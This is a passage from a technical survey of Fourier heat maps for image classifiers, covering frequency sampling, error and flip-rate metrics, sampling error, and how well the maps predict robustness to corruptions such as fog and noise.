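Resizing the photographs before adding the stripes changes the size of their details relative to the stripes. Tsuzuku and Sato trained on ImageNet photographs whose shorter side they had resized to between 256 and 480 pixels, then cropped to a 224-pixel square. A texture that repeats every 10 pixels at the smallest size repeats every 19 pixels at the largest, so the network learned to recognise the same detail over a nearly twofold range of frequencies. Test images are normally resized to one fixed size. Resizing them to 288 pixels instead of 256 before the crop would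 make the picture's contents 12.5% larger, but the stripes for each cell of the heat map would stay the same.

Enlarging small images has a stronger effect. If someone smoothly enlarges CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels to fine-tune an ImageNet network, the images still have almost no content above 16 cycles. About 98% of the full map then covers frequencies nearly absent from the fine-tuning images, and the results there depend heavily on pre-training.

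A full-range ImageNet map can skip most frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato trained single convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one sinusoid on a 32 by 32 grid, and found that the layers also responded strongly to sinusoids at neighbouring frequencies. Small filters can't separate frequencies that are close together in cycles per pixel. Neighbouring cells are seven times closer in frequency on a 224-pixel image than on a 32-pixel one, so testing every seventh frequency in each direction should preserve most of the pattern. This takes 514 distinct cells, about a quarter of the number in the 63 by 63 map. The central 15 by 15 cells are worth testing individually, because the frequency content of photographs changes fastest there.

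A regular grid is risky for vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches. With 16-pixel patches, any sinusoid whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both multiples of 14 looks the same in every patch. These frequencies make up a quarter of the coarse grid but only about 0.5% of the full map. Choosing one random frequency from each 7 by 7 block avoids overrepresenting them.

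### What to record in each cell

The error rate is easy to understand, but it includes the mistakes that the network makes without any stripes. Three networks of Soklaski and colleagues show how misleading this can be:

| Network | Clean error | Average error at norm 1 | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5.7% | 24% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix with sinusoids | 24.9% | 27% | 2 |
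| CIFAR-100, standard training | 25.5% | 55% | 30 |

The stripes hardly affect the CIFAR-100 network trained with sinusoids, but on a common colour scale it would look slightly more fragile than the standard CIFAR-10 network, and none of its cells would be dark blue. Subtracting each network's clean error from every cell of its map corrects this.

The increase in error is a net figure, because stripes also turn some wrong predictions into right ones. Let $a$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that go from one wrong class to another. With $E$ for the error in the cell, $E_0$ for the clean error and $F$ for the flip rate,

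$$E - E_0 = a - b, \qquad F = a + b + c$$

Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. Adding stripes to the images makes 80 correct predictions wrong, corrects 20 wrong ones and changes another 30 from one wrong class to another. The error rate is now 16%, the increase in error rate is 6 points and the flip rate is 13%.

The flip rate needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled images from the setting where a network will be used. But a network that ignores its input gets a perfect score. Tsuzuku and Sato report a flip rate of 0.0% for their VGG network on SVHN, both for random noise and for the most damaging sinusoid. Their other three convolutional networks had flip rates between 50.5% and 90.8% with the sinusoid. The VGG network may have been extremely robust, but it would also have a flip rate of 0.0% if training had failed and it gave every image the same class. Their table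 does not include clean error rates, which could rule this out.

Alongside their heat maps, Vaish and colleagues report a different measure, the "mean flip rate", which counts how often predictions change along a sequence of perturbed versions of an image.

Dividing by a reference network's error can also change which frequencies appear more affected. Ueno and colleagues report that OBD, an older pruning method, raised the error by 9.45% at low frequencies and 3.80% at high ones, relative to the full network. If the full network's error were 6% at low frequencies and 80% at high ones, these would be increases of 0.6 and 3 percentage points, so the damage would be larger at high frequencies.

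The mean corruption error, a standard score that averages such ratios over corruption types, has a similar effect. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has higher average accuracy on corrupted images than their standard network, 81% against 77%, but a worse mean corruption error, 108 against 100. Part of the reason is that its error on brightened images is 13%, compared with 5% for the standard network. This difference of only 8 points enters the score as a ratio of 2.6.

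The loss can show changes too small to alter any prediction. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each image contributes $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. An image with $p = 0.5$ contributes 0.7 and one with $p = 0.001$ contributes 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of a cell's value. Multiplying all the network's final scores by 2 also changes the loss without changing any prediction.

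For its own frequency tests, *Anatomy of a failure* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average,

$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

This is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so no single image can dominate. It needs no labels either, but it still depends on the scale of the scores.

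Soklaski and colleagues also record the calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at norm 4, standard training and AugMix have the same worst-cell error rate, but their worst calibration errors are 90% and 78% respectively. A 90-point gap means the network is almost certain of its answers while getting about nine in ten wrong, so a user could not detect these failures by looking for low confidence.

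Yin and colleagues also look inside the network. Let $z_h(X)$ be the output of layer $h$ for image $X$, and $\tilde X_{k,l}$ the image with the sinusoid added. The layer map averages the distance between the two outputs over $n$ images:

$$Z_h[k,l] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert z_h\!\left(X^{(i)}\right) - z_h\!\left(\tilde X^{(i)}_{k,l}\right)\right\rVert$$

They draw the map at five places in a Wide ResNet: the first convolutional layer, the three blocks that follow, and the final class scores. The first layer is linear before its activation function, so if pixel values aren't clipped, the image cancels out of the difference between the perturbed and clean outputs. The first layer's map therefore shows only how strongly its filters pass each frequency, while the maps for later layers also depend on the images.

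The values in a layer map have no natural unit. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 usually leaves the predictions unchanged but makes $Z_h$ ten times as large. Dividing $Z_h$ by the average distance between the layer's outputs for two different clean images makes it comparable across networks. A large change in a layer's output may also be harmless, if it is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

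All these measures reduce the output to one number per cell. *Neural Image Compression* notes this limitation for its maps of compression models, which show how much the output degrades on average but not which frequencies in the output are wrong.

### Sampling error

With $n$ independent images and a true error rate $E$, the standard error of a cell is

$$\sqrt{\frac{E(1-E)}{n}}$$

At an error rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.5 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. If Tsuzuku and Sato used minibatches of 128 images, as they did for training on the small datasets, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and much of the speckle in such a map would be noise.

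The measured error of the worst cell is biased upwards, as it is for the worst phase, but the bias is larger because a map has hundreds of cells. Suppose all 514 distinct cells of a CIFAR-10 map have a true error of 50%, and each uses its own sample of 1,000 images. The highest estimate will be about three standard errors too high, or 55%. With 128 images per cell, it will be about 63%. The bias is smaller in real maps, because only cells with a true error close to the maximum are likely to produce the highest estimate. As with phases, using separate images to choose the cell and to measure its error removes the bias.

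Whether cells share images also matters. If every cell uses the same 1,000 images and these happen to be harder than usual, the measured error is too high across the whole map. If the sampling errors of any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the average over the map has a standard error of 1.1 points, against 0.07 if each cell had its own independent sample. But sharing images reduces the standard error of the difference between two cells from 2.2 to 1.6 points, because a hard image raises the error in both. Shared images are therefore better for studying the map's pattern, and separate samples are better for estimating its average. Using the whole test set for every cell removes the need to choose.

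To compare two networks, it is best to test both on the same images with the same random signs or phases. Suppose that, in one cell, network A alone misclassifies 120 of 1,000 images and network B alone misclassifies 80. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.4. With separate images and error rates near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Even with shared images, about 26 of 514 cells will differ significantly at the usual 5% level if the networks are equally robust. Because the errors are correlated across cells, these false differences can form patches that look like real structure. Comparing a few frequency bands chosen in advance is safer than searching for cells that differ.

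Testing on more images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Ueno and colleagues trained each network three times from different random seeds. For the full network on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.03 points on clean images but 0.46 on corrupted ones. A heat map may therefore vary between runs even when clean accuracy is stable. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.46, a difference in average corrupted accuracy must exceed about 1 point to be significant at the 5% level.

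The error in a single cell probably varies more between runs than an average over many corruptions does. If a cell with an error near 50% has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the total uncertainty in that cell from one run is about 2.5 points with 1,000 images and 2.1 with 10,000. Reducing it further requires more runs. Even with unlimited images, the smallest significant difference between two methods in that cell is about 4.5 points with three runs each and 3 points with five.

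Measuring one particular trained network, such as a downloaded model, requires only enough images, but showing that one training method is more robust than another also requires several training runs of each, and five is a reasonable minimum. For CIFAR-10, comparing two methods therefore takes ten maps on the whole test set, or about seven hours at 2,000 images per second. For ImageNet, where repeated training is often too expensive, the coarse grid with a detailed centre has about 620 distinct cells. At the same speed, one map with 5,000 images per cell takes 26 minutes, and each cell's error rate has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points.

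## What maps of trained models show, and whether they predict robustness to real corruptions

In 2019, Yin and colleagues made heat maps of networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently. For CIFAR-10 they used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with many more filters per layer than usual, and tested each cell on 1,000 images with perturbations of norm 4. For ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and perturbations of norm 15.7.

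With standard training, both networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies, but the blue patch at the centre of the map became smaller. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect on the ImageNet map.

The loss at the centre is small, and the stripes cause only part of it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the error is 3.7% with standard training, 6.3% with Gaussian noise and 12.8% with adversarial training, so the maps would differ at the centre even without a perturbation. Yin and colleagues also added random noise of norm 8 that contained only the nine lowest frequencies, and the standard network's error was less than half that of either of the other two. This is good evidence of a real weakness in the network trained with Gaussian noise, because its error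 on unaltered images is only 1.7 times the standard network's. It is weak evidence for the adversarially trained network, whose error on unaltered images is already more than three times the standard network's.

The fourth kind of training was AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image transformations that a search algorithm chose for accuracy on ordinary images. Of the three ImageNet networks, the one trained with AutoAugment had the largest area of low and moderate error around the centre of its heat map, but it had higher error than the standard network at some frequencies.

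### Accuracy on corrupted images

If these maps predict robustness to common corruptions, Gaussian noise and adversarial training should help against corruptions that mainly change high frequencies and hurt against those that mainly change low ones. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured the share of each corruption's energy at high frequencies. With $C(X)$ for the corrupted image and $H$ for a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the measure is

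$$h(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}\right]$$

averaged over the validation images and the five severities. The filter keeps the 71% of cells with at least 3 cycles in both directions, so independent noise in every pixel has a value of about 0.71. The filter has one odd property: it removes one-pixel vertical stripes, which have no vertical cycles, so the measure counts them as low-frequency.

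For each training method, they plotted the change in accuracy on each corruption against $h(C)$ and fitted a straight line. With both Gaussian noise training and adversarial training, accuracy rose more on corruptions with more high-frequency energy and fell on several with little high-frequency energy. The table gives accuracies on some of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities.

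| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
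| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise (the grain of photographs taken in poor light) by 24 percentage points but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. The same trade-off also appeared on ImageNet-C, where this kind of training raised accuracy on shot noise from 43% to 68% and lowered it on fog from 57% to 47%.

The maps don't predict how much accuracy a network loses, though. Gaussian noise and adversarial training both shrink the blue patch at the centre of the map, but the network trained with Gaussian noise gets 57% of low-contrast images right and the adversarially trained one gets 77%. Part of the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on corrupted images comes from its lower accuracy on unaltered ones. From unaltered to low-contrast images, its accuracy falls by 10 points, compared with 14 for the standard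 network and 37 for the one trained with Gaussian noise. By this measure, adversarial training doesn't hurt robustness to low contrast, but it does hurt robustness to fog, which lowers that network's accuracy by 15 points and the standard network's by 6.

Frequency content also doesn't explain why results differ between types of blur. Training with Gaussian noise gains 24 points on frosted-glass blur, which also scrambles nearby pixels, but loses 4 points on motion blur.

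Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed filter in front of the first layer. A low-pass filter that passed only frequencies up to 7 cycles in each direction gave an average accuracy of 83% on CIFAR-10-C, the same as Gaussian noise training, but the gains were distributed differently across corruptions. With the filter, accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 89%, while accuracy on shot noise rose only from 68% to 74%. The filter still passes about 22% of the energy of pixel noise, and the network behind it was not trained on noise.

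The opposite filter blocks zero frequency and all purely horizontal and vertical stripes. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it on shot noise from 43% to 38%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on every corruption, by only about 2 points on fog but by 18 on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. These results support a link between frequency and robustness, because the filter changes only the frequencies in the training images.

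AutoAugment seems to avoid the trade-off, improving accuracy on all of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C except pixelation. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations from training because the test includes those corruptions. However, AutoAugment also includes operations such as histogram equalisation, which changes an image's contrast by spreading out its brightness values. The gain on low-contrast images may therefore come from training on similar changes as well as from robustness to low frequencies.

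### The fog-noise experiment

If robustness depended only on frequency content, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should help against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this with their fog noise, which gives every frequency an independent random strength:

$$\sum_{k,l} g_{k,l}\,U_{k,l}, \qquad g_{k,l} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{k,l}^2)$$

Here $\sigma_{k,l}$ is fog's typical strength at that frequency. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as intended, but accuracy on fog fell at every severity:

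| Severity of the fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

A lower clean accuracy could explain some of the 5-point gap at severity 1, but not why the gap widens as the fog gets more severe. Between severities 1 and 5, the standard network loses 22 points and the one trained on fog noise loses 45. Someone who chose between these two networks by the centre of their maps would have picked the less accurate one for foggy images.

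The average spectrum leaves out much of what fog does to a picture. The fog corruption in CIFAR-10-C adds a pale, cloudy pattern and reduces the original image's contrast. The cloud itself can only brighten pixels, although the rescaling that reduces contrast can darken bright areas. Fog noise is equally likely to brighten or darken any pixel. The cloud's shape also depends on the relationships between the phases of its frequencies, but in fog noise the phases are independent.

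The loss of contrast is probably the most important difference. Suppose a corruption multiplies an image's contrast by $c$, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves its mean brightness $\bar X$ alone. The change to the image is

$$C(X) - X = -(1-c)\,(X - \bar X)$$

This is a faint negative of the image. Apart from zero frequency, its spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's, so most of its energy is at low frequencies. But the corruption weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so calling it a low-frequency corruption describes photographs more than it describes the corruption. Fog partly behaves this way too. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* redraws the corruption spectra on a logarithmic scale, which makes fog's changes at higher frequencies visible.

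Two corruptions with the same spectrum can affect a linear classifier very differently. In the two-class example from earlier, the margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the weights add up to zero and there is no constant term, halving the contrast halves every score. No score changes sign, so the error stays at 2.3%. Random noise with the same average spectrum instead pushes the scores in either direction. If those pushes have a standard deviation of 1, the error rises to 7.9%.

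For stationary noise, meaning noise whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image, a map is all that the linear classifier needs. With one colour channel and noise power $P[k,l]$ at each frequency, the variance of the score's shift is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \sum_{k,l} |\hat W[k,l]|^2\,P[k,l]$$

A heat map that averages over phase measures $|\hat W|$, and the noise spectrum gives $P$. This calculation doesn't work for fog or low contrast, because those changes depend on the image.

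Unlike this classifier, deep networks are affected by low contrast, and training with noise could make them handle it worse. Training on images with random cloudy patterns encourages a network to ignore faint, broad variations in brightness, and in fog the object itself becomes such a variation. This would explain the result and why ordinary Gaussian noise training does so badly on low-contrast images, but no one seems to have tested it directly.

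Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason, compatible with this one. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore them and lose only a little accuracy. It can't do the same with low frequencies, because they contain much of what identifies the object.

Much broader training also did little to improve accuracy on fog. In another experiment, models were trained on all the available corruptions except one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 68% to 93% on shot noise and from 82% to 90% on contrast, but only from 90% to 91% on fog.

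### Where maps and corruption tests agree

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, found a clear match for randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. It also gives a certified radius, an $\ell_2$ distance within which no change to the image can alter that answer:

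$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$ give a radius of 0.32.

Their heat maps for CIFAR-10 use sinusoids of norm 4 and show the average radius instead of the error rate, so higher values are better. Misclassified images count as zero. For three training methods that all use Gaussian noise, the average radius was below 0.3 throughout the low and middle frequencies and high near the edge of the map. The results on corruptions matched this pattern. The radius fell least under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and most under brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast, with drops of up to 54% at the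 highest severity.

The second group of corruptions might just be harder. Sun and colleagues argue against this, noting that networks with other kinds of robust training keep a high accuracy on all of them. This supports their argument, but a network can keep its accuracy while its certified radius shrinks.

Heat maps of pruned networks also agree with their accuracy on corrupted images. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, removed 80% of the weights of a small convolutional network by several methods and mapped the results at norms 3, 4 and 6. Pruning during or after ordinary training raised the error by up to 10 points at some frequencies. Methods that select which random initial weights to keep, without training them, reduced the error over nearly the whole map, in places by up to 50 points. On CIFAR-10-C, the networks pruned during or after training were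 also less accurate than the full network, while those with untrained weights were more accurate.

In both studies the map gives the right ranking, but neither involves training on sinusoids or on noise with a chosen spectrum. Such training can improve the map more than it improves robustness to other corruptions.

### Training on the sinusoids themselves

Soklaski and colleagues added sinusoids to the image alterations in AugMix. Their results allow a direct comparison between changes in the heat map and changes in corruption error:

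| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average error over the map at norm 2 | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% | 27.0% |
| AugMix | 28% | 10.9% |
| AugMix with sinusoids | 9% | 9.9% |

From the first row to the second, the map's average falls by 18 points and the corruption error by 16. From the second row to the third, the map's average falls by another 19 points but the corruption error by only 1, so the size of the drop in one does not reliably predict the size of the drop in the other. The last network was trained on the test patterns, so its map mostly measures how well that training worked.

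The sinusoids reduce error more when the other training alterations are less varied. Without AugMix's other alterations, they reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 18.1%. When the other alterations were rotations, shears and shifts, they reduced it from 15.2% to 11.6%. Soklaski and colleagues also tried adding four alterations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as brightness and contrast, and the error stayed at 10.9%, so the gains from the sinusoids aren't just an effect of adding more alterations.

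On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, adding sinusoids to AugMix improved accuracy by more than 10 points for several kinds of noise and digital distortion, but reduced it for contrast and impulse noise. The paper's conclusion that there was no loss of robustness is therefore too strong. The drop on impulse noise is especially hard to explain in terms of frequency, because this corruption has plenty of high-frequency energy and the network's map improved at high frequencies.

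Soklaski and colleagues end by asking whether robustness to sinusoids in one part of the spectrum reliably indicates robustness to corruptions made up mainly of those sinusoids. The fog-noise experiment is a counterexample for low frequencies, and impulse noise appears to be one for high frequencies. It would be more useful to ask how much of the robustness transfers, and to which corruptions.

Vaish and colleagues provide the most evidence on this. They trained networks on images with a different random sinusoid added to each colour channel. For a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.7% to 88.2%, with no loss on unaltered images. When they added the sinusoids to PRIME, a strong set of image alterations, accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 90.6%. The AugMix results show the same diminishing return.

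Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with sinusoids raised its score on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.2%. Its score on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the objects, rose by about 2 points. The largest gains on individual corruptions were for types of noise, including two that are wave patterns. The robustness therefore seems to transfer, but most strongly to corruptions that resemble the training sinusoids.

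*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that transfer is limited in transformers too. Fine-tuning on one family of perturbations, such as blurs, improved accuracy on that family but not on others. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) nevertheless applies the sinusoid training of Vaish and colleagues beyond photographs, to networks that outline structures in MRI scans.

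### Reducing a map to one number

Soklaski and colleagues interpret the average error over a map as the damage from a randomly chosen sinusoid, and the highest error as the damage from an attacker who tests every cell and uses the most damaging one on all images.

The average error across the map is a poor predictor of robustness to fog or brightness changes, because most cells are far from the centre. On a CIFAR-10 map, only 49 of the 1,024 cells (5%) have at most 3 cycles in each direction. If a new training method raised the error in those cells by 30 points and lowered it by 5 points everywhere else, the average error would still fall by about 3 points.

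A better summary for a given corruption would weight each cell by the corruption's energy at that frequency. This is worth doing for noise. For fog, it would have wrongly favoured the network trained on fog noise, so a weighted average can't replace a test on the corrupted images.

Ueno and colleagues (2026) use the term "degradation rate" for their percentage increase in error after pruning:

$$D_{k,l} = 100 \times \frac{E^{\text{pruned}}_{k,l} - E^{\text{full}}_{k,l}}{E^{\text{full}}_{k,l}}$$

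Their pruning method modifies sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights that can change slightly without increasing the loss. The table compares their method with three existing ones on CIFAR-10, all with 90% of the weights removed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | $D$, low | $D$, high | $D$, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 96.1% | 78.2% | – | – | – |
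| OBD | 93.6% | 75.5% | 9.45 | 3.80 | 5.02 |
| HAP | 95.8% | 75.9% | 10.45 | 3.52 | 5.01 |
| AdaSAP | 89.6% | 67.7% | 12.46 | 15.29 | 14.68 |
| New method | 96.1% | 77.7% | 1.94 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The overall degradation rate ranks the four pruned networks in the same order as their accuracy on corrupted images. But clean accuracy gives this order too, so the agreement doesn't show that the heat map adds information beyond clean accuracy. Because the formula doesn't correct for clean error, a network that is worse on clean images tends to have a higher $D$ in every cell.

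The new method has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, as Ueno and colleagues claim, but OBD loses slightly less accuracy to corruption. Accuracy drops between clean and corrupted images by 18.4 points for the new method, 18.1 for OBD, 19.9 for HAP and 21.9 for AdaSAP. Most of the new method's advantage over OBD therefore comes from better accuracy in general.

The claim of smaller degradation at low frequencies has better support, since 1.94% is far below the other three values, but it still depends on the unstated norm and the uncertain boundary between low and high frequencies. The paper suggests that its CIFAR-10 maps may help explain the robustness gains on the ImageNet subset, but leaves the maps that could check this to future work.

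Diffenderfer and colleagues subtracted the full network's error from the pruned network's in each cell and plotted the difference in percentage points. This avoids the distortion from dividing by a different baseline error in each cell. Subtracting each network's own clean error first would also remove any difference between the networks that is present without the stripes.

### Transformers and pre-trained models

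*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies the heat map to a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Training uses half-size images for the first three quarters of the schedule, then full-size images with Gaussian noise in random patches. The paper compares this network's map with that of a network trained by the original DINOv2 method. The maps are computed from 500 images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so a cell with an error rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

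According to the paper, the new training reduces errors at high and medium frequencies, and most clearly around the centre of the map, but increases them at "mid-to-high" frequencies. These claims are hard to reconcile, and nobody could check them with a new map because the paper gives neither the boundaries of these bands nor the perturbation norm.

Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 46.8% to 52.9%, but 86% of the gain came from four kinds of noise, on which accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points. The average gain on the other 15 corruptions was 1.1 points. Accuracy rose by less than a point each on fog and brightness, and by 4.6 points on contrast.

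The noise patches explain most of this. Adding them to ordinary DINOv2 training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 22% to 49%, while using half-size images without the patches slightly reduced it. Accuracy on fog improved, but by less than the large improvement at the centre of the map would suggest.

The gain also disappeared at a larger scale. With a bigger transformer and the full ImageNet training set, the error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for DINOv2. At this scale, the paper claims only that the new schedule matches the original's robustness in less training time, and the result supports this. Training took 10.3 days instead of 16.6, but clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

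Vaish and colleagues mapped a ResNet-18 and compact transformers, which start with convolutional layers. Training with sinusoids made both kinds of network more robust at low and middle-to-high frequencies on ImageNet. This suggests that the effect isn't specific to convolutional networks, though both maps again measure robustness to patterns like those used in training.

Downloaded models often come with different preprocessing, which can also distort comparisons between them. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) examined why transformers trained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, did worse under Gaussian noise than transformers trained on labelled images. The two groups normalize their input images with different means and standard deviations. Giving the CLIP transformers the other group's values made them more robust. Different normalization could also cause a difference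 between two heat maps, so anyone who attributes the difference to CLIP training or architecture should first compare the models with the same normalization.

Recent frequency tests of chat models that accept images have used noise limited to particular frequency bands. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found similar flip rates in all bands and takes this as evidence against the idea that low frequencies dominate. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found clear differences between bands. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the noise in the first study probably had unequal energy across bands. Unlike a heat map, neither test separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal patterns.

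## Checking a map against other frequency measurements

A Fourier heat map measures frequency sensitivity, which is how much adding energy at a frequency changes the network's output or error. Frequency reliance is how much accuracy the network loses after removing the image's own content at that frequency. Only reliance indicates whether the network uses a frequency to recognise objects, so a red cell on the heat map is not enough to establish this.

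### Sensitivity without reliance, and reliance without sensitivity

A small linear classifier can show both mismatches at once. It has two classes, one colour channel and weights at just two frequencies, A and B. The stripes at A have an average strength of +4 in the first class and −4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. The minus sign means that the stripes are shifted by half a cycle. No image contains anything at B. The score is 0.5 times the strength at A plus 4 times the strength at B, so the margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier examples, and the error is 2.3%.

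Adding stripes of norm 1 with a random sign, at the phase that affects the score most, shifts the score by 0.5 at frequency A and by 4 at frequency B.

| Frequency | Error with added stripes | Error after removing the image's own content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7% | 50% |
| B | 48.9% | 2.3% |

The heat map is blue at A, the only frequency the classifier uses, and red at B, which contributes nothing. The stripes at A do little harm because they are weak compared with the images' own content there. The large weight at B does no harm until someone adds energy at B.

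The same contrast appears in the algebra. Let $F$ be the transform of the image, with phase $\beta$, and $\hat W$ the transform of the weights, with phase $\alpha$. Removing the image's content at an ordinary frequency and its mirror image lowers the score by

$$2\,|F[k,l]|\,|\hat W[k,l]|\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

The earlier formula for added stripes contains the weight $|\hat W|$ but not the image content $F$. A network relies on a frequency only if it has both a weight at that frequency and content for the weight to act on. In photographs, low frequencies are more like A and high frequencies more like B, so a heat map on its own will tend to exaggerate how much a network uses fine detail.

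### The input-gradient spectrum

Krishnamachari and colleagues measure sensitivity without adding any stripes. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take its Fourier transform, which gives the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier weights. To see why, write $x$ for the pixels, $x_f = \mathcal{F}x$ for their transform and $L$ for the loss. Since $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}x_f$, the chain rule gives

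$$\nabla_{x_f}L = (\mathcal{F}^{-1})^{*}\,\nabla_x L$$

where the star stands for the conjugate transpose. With the factor $1/\sqrt{HW}$, the transform is unitary, meaning that its inverse equals its conjugate transpose. So $(\mathcal{F}^{-1})^{*} = \mathcal{F}$, and

$$\nabla_{x_f}L = \mathcal{F}\,\nabla_x L$$

They then sum the power over rings. If $G$ is the transformed gradient and $r(k,l)$ the distance of a cell from the centre, rounded to a whole number, the share of ring $j$ is

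$$P_j = \frac{\sum_{r(k,l)=j}|G[k,l]|^2}{\sum_{r(k,l)\ge 1}|G[k,l]|^2}$$

This measurement is an average over 1,000 validation images. Each image requires one forward and one backward pass, so the measurement takes well under a hundredth of the computation of a CIFAR-10 heat map, which requires 514,000 classifications.

The results agree with their heat maps at norm 4. With standard training, the gradient is strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN, and the two heat maps differ in the same way. They also trained networks with a penalty on gradient power outside a chosen band. The red areas of the maps moved to that band too, which is better evidence than a match between two finished networks. However, they compared the results by eye and did not report a correlation.

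A ring's share of the gradient's power can mislead because outer rings have more cells. On a 32 by 32 grid, the ring at radius 3 has 16 cells and the ring at radius 12 has 68. If a linear classifier's gradient had equal power in every cell, the outer ring would have more than four times as much power as the inner one, although the classifier's heat map would be equally red at both radii. Dividing each $P_j$ by the number of cells in its ring fixes this. Keeping the full two-dimensional spectrum is better still, because it preserves direction.

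The shares also add up to 1, so they don't measure how sensitive the network is overall. This probably explains an apparent disagreement about training with Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues' maps show that it greatly reduces errors at high frequencies, but Krishnamachari and colleagues find that it shifts the gradient spectrum only slightly towards low ones. If noise training shrinks the gradient at most frequencies, errors fall sharply across the map while the shares barely change. The shares and the map's errors are only loosely connected. One penalty that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested spreads the gradient evenly over all frequencies. It cut the average error over the map at norm 4 from 68.5% to 51.3% on CIFAR-10, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-100, where the average was 85.1% without the penalty and 85.4% with it.

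The gradient is averaged over red, green and blue before it is transformed, so opposite weights for two colours cancel. The fair comparison is therefore with a channel-aligned map. Transforming each channel separately and adding the powers would give a result closer to a random-sign map.

Finally, the gradient describes infinitely small changes, and stripes of norm 4 are large, so a map made at a small norm should match the gradient best. If the two disagree at a small norm even after these corrections, a programming error is the first thing to suspect.

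### Removing or keeping frequency bands

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on part of the spectrum is to delete that part from the test images and measure accuracy again. Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only the frequencies within a given radius of the spectrum's centre. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the share of cells each filter keeps.

| Training | Unfiltered | Radius 11 (37%) | Radius 7 (15%) | Radius 5 (8%) |
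|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
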